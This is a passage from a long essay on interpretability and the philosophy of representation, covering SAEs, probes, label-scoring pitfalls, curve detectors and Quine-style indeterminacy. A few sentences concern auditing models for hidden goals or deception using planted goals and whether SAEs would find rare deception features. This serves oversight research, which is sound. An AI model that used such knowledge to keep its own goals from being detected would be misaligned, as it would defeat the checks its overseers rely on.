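The theorem guarantees that A is some function of B, but it doesn't limit how complicated the function is or identify where in a network to look. Bob can even use X₁ as his latent. In the coin example, he could store the first 500 flips and never think about bias. The guarantee would still hold, because anyone could estimate the bias by counting the heads, but most people would hesitate to say that Bob has the concept of bias. Translation in this sense means that someone could recover the variable from what Bob stores.

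Wentworth and Lorell give an intuitive argument that real learners will do more than this. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so computing it helps a system that can pass along only limited information. It is also the largest variable that each observation reveals, which makes it useful to a system that can't rely on any single input. They don't prove that a trained network will represent natural latents explicitly, and they acknowledge that agents still have to find out which words refer to which latents.

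The trials in *Elementary condensation* provide some early evidence on how to find such variables. In a tiny network trained on the three-word example, a linear probe recovered the topic perfectly. On artificial data with seven planted shared concepts, SAE features came 86% of the way to the best possible condensation score. But when the shared concept was the identity of the first word, out of 50 possible words, the SAE did worse than principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which activations vary most. The SAE had split the concept into separate features for words like "gym" and "pen". The trials compared methods by score and didn't test whether two good representations find the same concepts.

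They also showed that researchers can locate a concept and still disagree about what it covers. The topic correlates with all three words. But the network predicts words in order and has no information about the topic until it has processed the first one, so deleting the topic feature worsens its predictions of only the second and third words. Researchers who judge the feature by its effects would therefore say it is about two words, while those who judge it by what it carries information about would say it is about all three.

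## The view that a unit's meaning depends on its function

Suppose researchers have labelled a unit in an image network "dog", and it fires on a photograph of a cat. Either the label is wrong or the unit has misfired. If a correct label only has to predict the unit's activity, the label is wrong in every such case. But if the network then classifies the cat as a dog, most people would say that it mistook one animal for the other. That explanation works only if the unit means "dog" even when it fires on a cat.

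The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that many philosophers think a representation must be capable of being mistaken. If a state means "dog", applying it to a cat has to be an error. A unit's content therefore can't simply be whatever activates it. On the view that grew out of this argument, content depends on the unit's function, which the unit can fail to perform.

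### Why correlation can't decide

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. This makes error impossible, because if a cat activates a "dog" unit, the unit represents cats too. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, since the unit's meaning becomes "dog or cat in poor light or fox seen from behind" and so on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* adds that a dog affects an observer through a chain of causes, such as the light it reflects, and we can't tell from correlation which link in the chain the state is about. This is especially clear in an image network, which computes the unit's value from the pixels. Some description of the pixels will always predict that value perfectly, so no label about animals can do better.

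More data would only make the list of what activates the unit more accurate. Counting only what activates it in good conditions, such as sharp, well-lit photographs, may not help either, because some cats might activate it even then. If we define good conditions as those in which only dogs activate the unit, we have assumed that it represents dogs, which is what we were trying to establish.

Stray activations aren't always errors. Someone who hears about a friend's childhood dog might remember a cat they once had without mistaking the dog for a cat. Similarly, a language model's "cat" feature might be active on text about dogs because cats are likely to come up next.

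Fodor's own solution was asymmetric dependency, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates to 1987. Roughly, cats activate the unit only because dogs do, and dogs would still activate it if cats didn't. But Fodor's theory applies to an "intact" perceiver, which seems to mean one whose parts are working properly, so it may need the idea of function too.

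### Content as a job

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound. Only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so pumping is the heart's function. A heart that can't pump still has that function but fails to perform it. Function-based theories of content apply the same idea to representations.

Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A doorbell's ring indicates, or carries the information, that someone is at the door if the bell rings only when someone is there. In his example, people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels start ringing them, so the ring no longer indicates a visitor. We can still say that the bell's function is to indicate one, so a ring caused by a squirrel is a false alarm.

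Ruth Millikan instead explains a representation's content through whatever uses it, which she calls its consumer. The content is the condition that had to hold for that use to succeed. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash means danger. The signal didn't have to be reliable, as long as it coincided with danger often enough for diving to help on balance.

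Nicholas Shea argues that both learning and evolution can establish functions, which makes the view easier to apply to neural networks. Suppose later layers use the "dog" unit to produce the answer "dog". During training, that answer was correct only when the picture contained a dog. The unit therefore means "dog", and it is wrong when it fires on a cat.

### What the frog's eye tells the frog

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, and this usually gets it a fly. When it snaps at a small dark pellet that someone rolls past, it is mistaken if the state in its visual system means "food", but not if the state means "small, dark, moving thing".

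Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine which of these contents is correct. If flies and small, dark, moving things always occurred together where frogs evolved, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other. The standard reply is that selection depends on causes. A heart's thumping always occurred together with its pumping, but only the pumping caused hearts to spread. This reply works for hearts but not for the frog, because both properties contributed to the frog's survival. The frog caught the fly by detecting something small, dark and moving, and it survived because the fly was nutritious.

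Millikan chooses "frog food", since snapping helped only when there was food. One objection is that her reasoning makes the content too specific. Snapping also didn't help when the fly was infected or a crow was nearby, so the state might have to mean "uninfected food with no crow around".

Karen Neander holds that a frog's visual system represents the visible features of its prey. The system doesn't react to nutritional value, so evolution can't have selected it for doing so. Her account still allows for mistakes, because a frog with a certain kind of brain damage will snap at an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

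The same dispute arises for the image models that identified fish partly by the anglers' fingers. A unit in such a model could mean "fish" by Millikan's reasoning, so it would be wrong about a photograph of fingers holding a sandwich. Neander's reasoning implies that the unit would mean something like "scales or gripping fingers", so it would be right about the same photograph. Neander's label is more useful for predicting what will activate the unit, and Millikan's is more useful for explaining why the network's answer was a mistake. The philosopher Frances Egan, commenting on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, doubts that any theory based on information or function can pick out contents as precise as those we assume mental representations have.

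### Harding's criteria

A researcher with a network to interpret needs something to test. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that many philosophers accept and turns each into an experiment. We choose a task, a layer of the network, and a property of the inputs, such as whether a word is a noun. The layer represents the property if it meets these criteria:

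1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the network uses that information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

To test for information, researchers train a probe to predict the property Z from the activations h. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

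where H again stands for entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The probe's average prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) can't be lower than H(Z | h), so a good probe guarantees a minimum amount of information. If half of the pictures contain dogs, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about dogs.

To show that the network uses the information it encodes, researchers change the activations so that probes become less certain about the property, while probes for other properties still give the same predictions. The output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model is continuing "the man with the children" and gives "is" a 99% probability and "are" 1%. If removing information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was"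 instead, its output may be worse, but the change is unrelated to grammatical number.

To illustrate the test for misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. To check this explanation, we change the activations until probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If the explanation is right, BERT should now give a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

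An ordinary interchange intervention is less suited to this test because we have to assume that the network represented the other sentence correctly. The intervention shows what would happen if the network were in the state it enters on the other sentence, which may not be the state it would be in if it had got this sentence right.

These tests depend on probes, and a probe may not read the activations the way the later layers do. Harding therefore requires each change to have the intended effect on every plausible probe. In practice, this means training several probes and testing each change on all of them. She suggests using only probes that could work the way the later layers do, for example by excluding those that succeed only by memorizing.

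### A method that removes too much

Harding uses these criteria to assess Iterative Null Space Projection, a common way of deleting a property from a network's state. Researchers train a linear probe for the property and remove the directions it relies on. They then train a new probe on what remains and repeat until no linear probe succeeds.

The method can remove too little, so a nonlinear probe can sometimes still recover the property. If the later layers also recover it nonlinearly, the output might not change even though the network uses the property.

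Deleting a feature can also remove too much. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, (x, y), and one probe detects dogs from x + y while another detects outdoor scenes from x. The state (1, 1) scores 2 for "dog" and 1 for "outdoors". Deleting "dog" by removing everything along the diagonal direction (1, 1) leaves (0, 0), so both scores fall to zero. If the network's answer gets worse, we can't tell which loss was responsible.

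Harding still thinks the method gives some rough evidence of use. But her test only requires probes to become less certain, and a smaller change would achieve that with less damage to other properties. She suggests adjusting the activations gradually, with a penalty whenever the probes for other properties change their predictions.

### Applying the criteria to the "dog" unit

Suppose the "dog" unit passes the tests for information and use. Its activity predicts which photographs contain dogs, and lowering it on those photographs makes the network less likely to answer "dog". We can now return to the cat and lower the unit to a value at which probes report no dog. What we should conclude depends on how the network's answer changes:

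| Answer before | Answer after | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Cat | The unit was wrong about the cat |
| Dog | Dog | The mistake probably came from somewhere else, or another unit repeated it |
| Cat | Cat, but with less confidence | The unit helps to recognize cats too, so the label "dog" is too narrow |

So an intervention can provide evidence about whether the label or the unit is wrong, even when the unit's activity would be the same either way. For example, if later layers combine a "furry pet" unit with a whiskers unit to recognize cats, then firing on cats is part of the "furry pet" unit's function.

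The test doesn't settle the frog dispute, though. Suppose the cat has floppy ears, and lowering the unit changes the answer from "dog" to "cat". If the unit means "dog", the change corrected an error, but if it means "floppy ears", the change made the unit misrepresent the ears and happened to improve the answer. Harding acknowledges that her criteria don't amount to a full theory of content and do little to determine which of several contents a state has.

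The result also depends on the task, which the researcher chooses. If the task is to find pets, firing on a cat is not a mistake. Better information also doesn't always lead to better answers. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of someone who navigates Toronto with an accurate map held the wrong way round. They will reliably get lost, but the map still represents the city. A model trained to give wrong answers could use accurate information to work out which answers to avoid. Yetman therefore requires that a representation enable robust behavior, which survives small changes in circumstances, whether or not it succeeds.

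### Whether training gives units functions

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes representations as parts of a system that have the function of carrying information about something outside the system. It recommends distinguishing the part (the vehicle) from what it represents (the content), because researchers use "feature" for both. But nobody designed the "dog" unit, and it didn't evolve, so it isn't obvious where its function would come from.

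*The Concept of Representation in ML* approaches this question through Donald Davidson's thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a living person. If content depends on evolutionary history, this "Swampman" has no thoughts about anything, although his brain works just like the original's. Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but thinks they can acquire it once he learns from his successes and failures. A neural network gets its abilities from training, so its units could acquire content in the same way.

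The case for functions is in one respect clearer in networks than in animals, because training adjusts each weight to reduce a known measure of error. A unit may therefore have its present form because it helped with a task. But training can also leave by-products, like the heart's thumping, so we need evidence that a given unit has a function. Harding points out further complications for language models. Developers train them first to predict text and then, with different objectives, to be useful in other ways. Models can also learn a new task from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, and it is unclear whether such learning gives their states new functions.

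Because a language model is trained on text, its units may have functions that concern only words. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) reports an argument by Mollo and Millière that language models can acquire functions involving the world, which would make their states correct or incorrect about the things words refer to. According to Harding, Mollo and Millière think later training, beyond text prediction, encourages this. If they are right, a "deception" feature could be about deception and not just about text that describes it.

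The function that training establishes may not be the one the designers wanted. Suppose the people who labelled the training pictures called every wolf a dog. The unit's firing on wolves then helped the network match the labels, so its function would seem to include detecting wolves, and firing on them would not be an error. Similarly, a reporter trained on the verdicts of people who were fooled by a hacked camera would be performing its function when it reports that a stolen diamond is safe.

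Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, raises a related objection to theories such as Dretske's and Millikan's. Because these theories derive content from what a state tracks, they have difficulty allowing for errors that occur every time. For example, our experiences might always represent objects as having colors they don't have. Someone who thinks the unit is wrong about wolves would have to appeal to a standard other than the training labels, such as what the designers intended.

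### Whether content explains anything

A skeptic can grant all this and still deny that we need to talk about content. We know every weight and can record every activation, so we can give a complete causal account of why the network called the cat a dog without mentioning dogs. Harding allows that the skeptic might be right, and that describing models as representing language could be entirely misleading. Yetman quotes William Ramsey's complaint that researchers apply "representation" to almost any state between a network's input and output, which makes the word nearly useless.

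Yetman answers that a causal account of each case can miss what the cases have in common. In an example from Shea, a squirrel reaches a bird feeder by many different routes. A description of its muscles and nerves would differ for every route, but the squirrel's goal and its sense of where things are explain all of them. An explanation also has to be informative, so a tautology like "what happens, happens" doesn't qualify, even though it covers every case.

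This seems right, but it makes content only as useful as the predictions it supports. "The network mistook the cat for a dog" predicts that the network will also caption the photograph wrongly, count one dog too many, and do better on both tasks if we correct the unit. A skeptic can accept these predictions and still regard content as a convenient summary of many causal facts. But the skeptic's objection succeeds against any label that predicts nothing beyond the unit's activity.

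## Whether an interpretation can be checked without circularity

A check on a label is circular if the label would pass whether or not it was true. Early in the twentieth century, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof, and a commission of experts was satisfied. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, and Hans failed. The earlier tests were honest, but Hans had passed them by reading small cues in the questioner's posture rather than by doing arithmetic.

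Šekrst and Geld, who use this example, require a check on an explanation to be independent, meaning that it can refute the explanation and relies on something the explanation was not shaped to fit. The reconstruction score of a natural language autoencoder is not independent, because the reconstructor is trained together with the verbalizer. An intervention on the original model can be independent, and a description then gets credit in proportion to how many of its predictions come true.

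### Testing a label on the examples that suggested it

An explainer given five pictures of poodles that activate a neuron will write a label that fits those pictures. If researchers test the label on the same pictures, it will pass however the neuron behaves elsewhere. Testing on held-out pictures helps less if they also come from the strongest activations, since they probably share whatever misled the explainer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower scores on randomly chosen text than on a mixture of random and top-activating text. The SAE features still scored higher than the baseline methods, so including top-activating text had inflated the scores without changing which method scored best.

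Researchers can also make new inputs from the label. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses each proposed label for a neuron in an image network as a prompt for an image generator, and measures how often the resulting pictures strongly activate the neuron. The pictures that most activated one neuron had suggested two labels, small round whiskers and a curly, dense coat. Generated pictures of curly coats strongly activated the neuron 98% of the time, and generated pictures of whiskers only 26%. This was a good reason to drop the whisker label, even though the original pictures had supported it.

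In one network, inputs generated from this method's labels activated the labeled neurons 86% of the time on average, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. Part of that lead probably comes from discarding labels that do badly on the same measure. Like other tests on generated inputs, this measure can't show that a label is too narrow.

### The same model as author and examiner

*DECODE* calls it a self-referential loop when language models both write and score the explanations. The two models may share a mistaken or unusual reading of a label. Suppose the explainer labels a feature for legal documents "formal tone", and the scorer predicts from that label that the feature will fire only on legal documents. The label will score well, but a human reader will expect the feature to fire on wedding invitations too.

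*DECODE* tries to avoid circularity by borrowing a practice from qualitative research, in which several people independently categorize the same interviews and compare results. Three explainers label each feature, three metrics score the labels, and agreement is treated as a sign of reliability. People then review selected features and decide what went wrong with the bad ones. The SAE may have split a concept arbitrarily or produced a feature with no coherent pattern, or the explainer may have missed a pattern in the spelling or context. A classifier trained on these decisions extends them to the rest of the 16,384 features.

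Agreement is good evidence only if the explainers tend to make different mistakes, and *DECODE* concedes that they may have the same biases. They also see the same excerpts. Suppose each of three explainers mislabels 20% of features, and those that mislabel the same feature always give it the same wrong label. If their errors are independent, then when all three agree, they are wrong only 1.5% of the time. If half of each explainer's errors instead come from misleading excerpts that all three have seen, and the rest are independent, that figure rises to 14%.

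So the remedy is to vary what the explainers have in common, not just to add more explainers. Researchers could give them different samples of text, or compare a label based on a feature's inputs with one based on its effects on the output. A misleading sample of text does not influence a label based on effects.

### Answers the examiner already has

A grader can recognize only the concepts available to it. Ji and colleagues choose their labels from a fixed list of 1,200 or 3,000 concepts. If the right concept isn't on the list, their test can usefully reject every candidate, but it can't identify the missing one. A test that only picks the best fit from the list can't even reject them all. People who grade an AI system's answers have the same limitation, so a human simulator passes every test they can grade.

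Published findings seem to offer a better answer key. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that designs its own experiments, and asked it to explain the parts of circuits that people had already analyzed. A circuit is a group of components that together perform a task. GPT-5 then matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the published descriptions. The agent appeared competitive with human experts on the six tasks, but the test had several weaknesses:

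- Claude showed signs of having memorized the published analysis of at least one task, and could guess others from superficial cues.
- The judge had to pick one of the published descriptions. One task had only two, so a judge choosing at random would be right about half the time.
- The answer key was sometimes doubtful. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts that token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

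A mismatch might therefore come from a problem with the key, and a match might come from recall. Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no key, based on whether components can replace one another. If two components do the same job, swapping them should make little difference.

### Finding and confirming by the same method

Suppose a researcher measures how strongly each of 10,000 features affects refusals on one set of prompts, and none of the features has any real effect. By chance, the top feature will typically appear to have an effect nearly four standard errors above zero. Rerunning the experiment on the same prompts will give the same result, because the network produces the same outputs for the same inputs. Testing the feature on new prompts will show that the apparent effect was due to chance.

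Testing on new prompts doesn't correct a bias in the method, though. A diagonal direction of the kind Makelov and colleagues warn about would pass the test on every new pair of inputs. Finding this mistake requires a method without the same flaw, such as examining the later weights.

Psychologists had a similar difficulty with traits like anxiety, which they can't observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl argued in 1955 that a test of such a trait is valid only if the trait has a definite place in a network of laws that connect it to other traits and to observations. Campbell and Fiske added in 1959 that measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits by the same method. Otherwise the correlations may reflect the method rather than the traits.

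This gives demanding criteria for interpreting neural networks. Before a researcher says that some units are a network's refusal mechanism, independent methods should have picked out the same units. The units shouldn't explain the network's arithmetic equally well, and none should be superfluous. Their weights and position in the network should allow them to cause refusals. The researcher should also have said beforehand which measurement, on which data, would refute the claim. Otherwise, the researcher could explain away almost any failure, for example by saying that the mechanism is distributed or depends on context.

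### What a meaningless unit would score

A score of 0.85 sounds good until one learns that a unit with nothing to find would have scored 0.83. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, looked for this baseline by training SAEs on networks that had learned nothing. They used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared several versions of each:

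- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average size and spread, with or without its original word embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the input);
- a control in which each token got a new random vector every time it occurred.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 features from each SAE. On fuzzing, scores for the trained and randomized versions of the largest model overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between the trained and randomized versions was wider in the smallest models.

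The labels for the random networks can be correct. Any given word is absent from most text, and a random network can preserve much of this sparsity. An SAE can therefore find a feature that fires on "cat", and "the word 'cat'" is a correct label for it. A high score shows that the label predicts the feature's activity, but not that the network has learned anything.

The number of different tokens that activate a feature did differ between the trained and random models. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random ones they continued to respond to one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. *SAEBench* (2025) made a similar comparison and also found only slightly higher label scores for the trained model. The trained model did much better on sparse probing,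 which tests whether a few features are enough to identify a given concept, but a random model's activations contain less usable information for probes to begin with.

Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE instead of the language model. Besides the interpretability scores reported earlier, they tested whether features could be used to edit one fact without affecting others, such as changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language French. A partly random SAE scored 0.73 and a fully trained one 0.72, so even a test based on interventions didn't distinguish them.

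However, the best-performing baseline was only partly random. Each feature's direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with almost any direction training might favor. When the directions were fixed, editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30% of features had interpretability scores above 0.7. So training has an effect that the tests can detect, but a high score doesn't show that the SAE has found the network's own features.

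### What an unread label would score

A scorer can sometimes do well without the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs SAE features. The active excerpts were 17 tokens long and cut around the strongest activation, so the peak was on the middle token in 91% of them. A rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive excerpts) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

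The website doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks in inactive excerpts were instead placed at random, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. But a rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969. OpenAI's original simulation data had a similar flaw. Each neuron's most activating excerpts came first in the file, and predicting activity on the first five gave a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

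Something that never saw the label could have scored as high, so a high score doesn't establish that a label is good. The result doesn't show that the language models relied on the middle token, though. In the few excerpts where that token pointed to the wrong answer, the models rarely gave that answer. Chen had also specified in advance a test of whether this cue changes which features score best, and the test didn't show that it does.

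An easy remedy is to give the scorer another feature's label and see whether the score drops sharply. On natural text cut at random points, a commercial model's predictions had a correlation with the real activations of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled labels. The first correlation is modest, but it must come from the labels.

### Whether a score can be repeated

A good baseline still isn't enough if the same feature gets a different score each time. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tested this with SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, using four scoring methods (simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity). The researchers changed one part of the pipeline at a time: the body of text, the random draw of examples, the explainer, or the wording of the label. They then computed an intraclass correlation for each case:

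ICC = B / (B + W)

Here B is the variance due to stable differences between features, and W is the variance in a single feature's score from one condition to another. An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and values below 0.5 conventionally count as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when there are no stable differences. Each cell gives the result for Pythia and then for Apertus:

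| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The random draw is the most worrying row, because the choice of examples is arbitrary. For simulation on Pythia, it accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. For purity, the draw accounted for 67% and 62% on the two models. The type of SAE mattered most for detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 11% and the body of text for 50%. Across all four methods and both models, the pipeline choices together outweighed the choice of SAE.

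Some of the variation is legitimate, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia than on GitHub. But scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, two general text collections. The ten best features on one overlapped with the ten best on the other less than would be expected by chance. A low ICC can also mean that the features are all about equally easy to label, so there are few stable differences to find.

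Average scores were more stable, with the mean detection score on Pythia staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text. Sampling errors should largely cancel over a couple of hundred features, so comparing two SAEs by their averages is more defensible than trusting one feature's score, provided the rest of the pipeline is the same. Averaging doesn't help auditors, because they need to know about one particular feature.

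The study also found that labels written under different conditions stayed similar in meaning even when their scores varied widely. This matters for *DECODE*'s use of agreement, because explainers can agree about a feature even when its score is unreliable.

### Networks with planted answers

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by using artificial data whose true features they already know. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with the same number of features on these activations. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered directions were among the most common. This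 is a concern for anyone using SAEs to look for deception, which is presumably rare in most text.

The result depends on what the researchers planted. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs could recover planted directions almost perfectly when they had enough features and the right sparsity penalty. Korznikov and colleagues point out that earlier tests used about twice as many directions as dimensions, instead of 32 times as many. Nobody knows which ratio is closer to that of a real language model, or whether a real model's states are sums of such directions.

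Tests with planted answers can therefore show that a method doesn't work in general, but they support its results on real networks only to the extent that the test networks resemble real ones. This limits their use in audits for hidden goals, where, as Šekrst and Geld warn, auditors have few other checks.

### The evidence for curve detectors

The best-supported labels in the field show what can be done without planted answers. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argued in *Zoom In* (2020) that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves at particular orientations, and examined them further in *Curve Detectors* (2020) and *Curve Circuits* (2021). Their case has seven parts:

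| Evidence | Finding | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized images | Images adjusted to activate the neuron as much as possible contain curves | The neuron's activity |
| Photographs | The strongest activations come from curves at the expected orientation | Activity, and the choice of photographs |
| Drawings | Curves activate the neuron at the right orientation, while straight lines and sharp corners don't do so strongly | Activity, and the choice of drawings |
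| Rotation | As a picture turns, the neuron fades and the one for the next orientation takes over | Activity of the whole family of neurons |
| Incoming weights | The weights combine earlier features, such as lines, in a way that would detect a curve | Labels for earlier neurons |
| Outgoing weights | Later neurons use the curve detectors for shapes such as circles and spirals | Labels for later neurons |
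| Handmade network | Weights set by hand, following the same method, also produce curve detectors | The method inferred from the weights |

These seven confirmations aren't all independent, because the first four all measure when the neurons are active. Those four do have different weaknesses. In photographs, curves usually belong to round objects, so the neurons might be responding to the objects. Their response to drawings of bare curves rules this out. Optimized images don't depend on anyone's choice of photographs. But all four could miss a rare second trigger, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge.

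The weights are a partly separate source of evidence. An unlucky choice of pictures doesn't affect them, but interpreting them relies on labels for earlier neurons, such as "line", that rest on those neurons' activity. The handmade network helps because if the researchers had misread the weights or mislabeled the earlier neurons, a network built on their reading probably wouldn't have detected curves. Its success shows that the method works, and the similarity of its weights to InceptionV1's is the reason to think that InceptionV1 uses the same method.

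Few other labels could get this much support. Anyone can draw a curve at a chosen angle, but there is no comparable way to produce an example of deception without everything that usually accompanies it. Lines and curves are also close to the pixels, so the argument depends on only a short chain of labels.

### Checking an instrument without a trusted instrument

In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins described a general form of this problem, which he called the experimenter's regress. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, but other groups built detectors and found none. To know whether a detector was good, they had to know whether it gave the right result. But the right result depended on whether there were detectable waves, and finding that out required a good detector. Collins concluded that experiments alone couldn't end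 the dispute, and that scientists ended it partly by social means.

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that Weber's critics had better reasons than this suggests. For instance, they had sent artificial pulses of known size into the detectors, and their method of analysis found these pulses more reliably than Weber's did. Collins answered that this assumes real gravitational waves resemble the artificial pulses. Planting features or secrets in a model likewise lets researchers test an interpretation method against a known answer, but applying the result to what a model learns on its own assumes that it resembles what was planted.

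Thermometers are a more hopeful case. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang asks how anyone could have known that mercury expands evenly with temperature, since checking this would require a reliable thermometer already. The choice of fluid mattered. If we mark the freezing and boiling points of water as 0 and 100 on several thermometers and divide the scales evenly, then when the mercury one reads 50, an alcohol one reads about 44 and one filled with water reads less than 30.

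In the 1840s the chemist and physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers without assuming that any fluid was right. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, since a thing can't have two temperatures at once. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed well even when he varied the density of the air, so he preferred them. His test counted against mercury without proving that air was correct.

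Chang calls the larger process epistemic iteration, in which each stage relies on the one before and then corrects it. People began with the sensation of hot and cold, which was good enough to show that the fluid in a tube rises when things get hotter. They then trusted the instrument over the sensation when the two conflicted, as when the same lukewarm water feels cold to one hand and warm to the other.

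Label scores would currently fail Regnault's test, because a feature can get quite different scores on two random samples of the same text. This is a reason to make the scores more consistent before arguing about what they measure. Larger samples should reduce the variation between samples, but not the differences between explainers.

A circle of assumptions is harmful if a mistake inside it would never cause a visible disagreement. If a verbalizer and its reconstructor both swap "cat" and "dog", every round trip succeeds, so more round trips won't reveal the mistake. Testing a label on the examples that suggested it, or confirming an intervention by repeating it, is harmful in the same way, but researchers can easily fix this by testing the label on new inputs and checking the intervention with a second method. They can add a missing baseline just as easily.

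The argument for the curve detectors is also circular, since the labels for lines, curves and circles support one another. But a wrong label would have caused problems elsewhere, such as weights that made no sense or a handmade network that didn't work, so researchers could have found and corrected the mistake. Researchers can gradually correct a limited vocabulary in the same way if their tests can reject every available label, because repeated rejections show where they need a new concept.

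Claims about a production model's hidden goal are the hardest to check. Researchers can calibrate their methods on planted goals and test what the claimed goal predicts about the model's behavior under intervention. But if the goal is well hidden, they may have few chances to see a prediction fail. The fewer they have, the more they must rely on the assumption that planted and natural goals look alike inside a network.

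## Whether there is only one correct interpretation

Two conflicting interpretations can both pass the same non-circular test. Further tests may rule one of them out, but several philosophers have argued that some conflicting interpretations would pass every possible test. They argued this about human languages and scientific theories, and interpretability researchers have since found close parallels in neural networks.

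### Rabbits and rabbit parts

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist learning a language that nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist naturally writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and brief stages in a rabbit's life, and the word might apply to those instead. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one.

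To test whether "gavagai" means a whole rabbit or a rabbit part, the linguist could point to the rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" wouldn't settle the question, because the linguist also had to translate the local word for "same". If that word means "belongs with", someone who uses "gavagai" for rabbit parts would also say yes. Quine concluded that translation manuals could conflict with each other even though each fits everything the speakers are disposed to say.

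Quine thought that if two translation manuals both fit all the speakers' dispositions, there is no further fact about which is right. This is different from having too little evidence. A detective may never learn which of two suspects committed a crime, but there is still a fact about who did it. For networks, too, rival interpretations that no test could separate are different from those that nobody has separated yet.

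### Relabelling the planets

Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things and not what the things or relations are. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would leave us knowing almost nothing, and Russell admitted he was right. For example, some relation puts a pebble, Paris and last Tuesday in order, if only because we can define one by listing the pairs: pebble before Paris, pebble before Tuesday, Paris before Tuesday. So if we know only that some relation puts these things in order, we know nothing about them except how many there are. The same is true of more complicated structures, as long as there are enough things to fill the places.

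In 1981 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar argument to show that the truth of our sentences can't determine what our words refer to. We can see how it works in a small language about three planets:

| Expression | Ordinary reading | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Mercury" | Mercury | Venus |
| "Venus" | Venus | Earth |
| "Earth" | Earth | Mercury |
| "is inhabited" | Earth | Mercury |
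| "is closer to the Sun than" | Mercury–Venus, Mercury–Earth, Venus–Earth | Venus–Earth, Venus–Mercury, Earth–Mercury |

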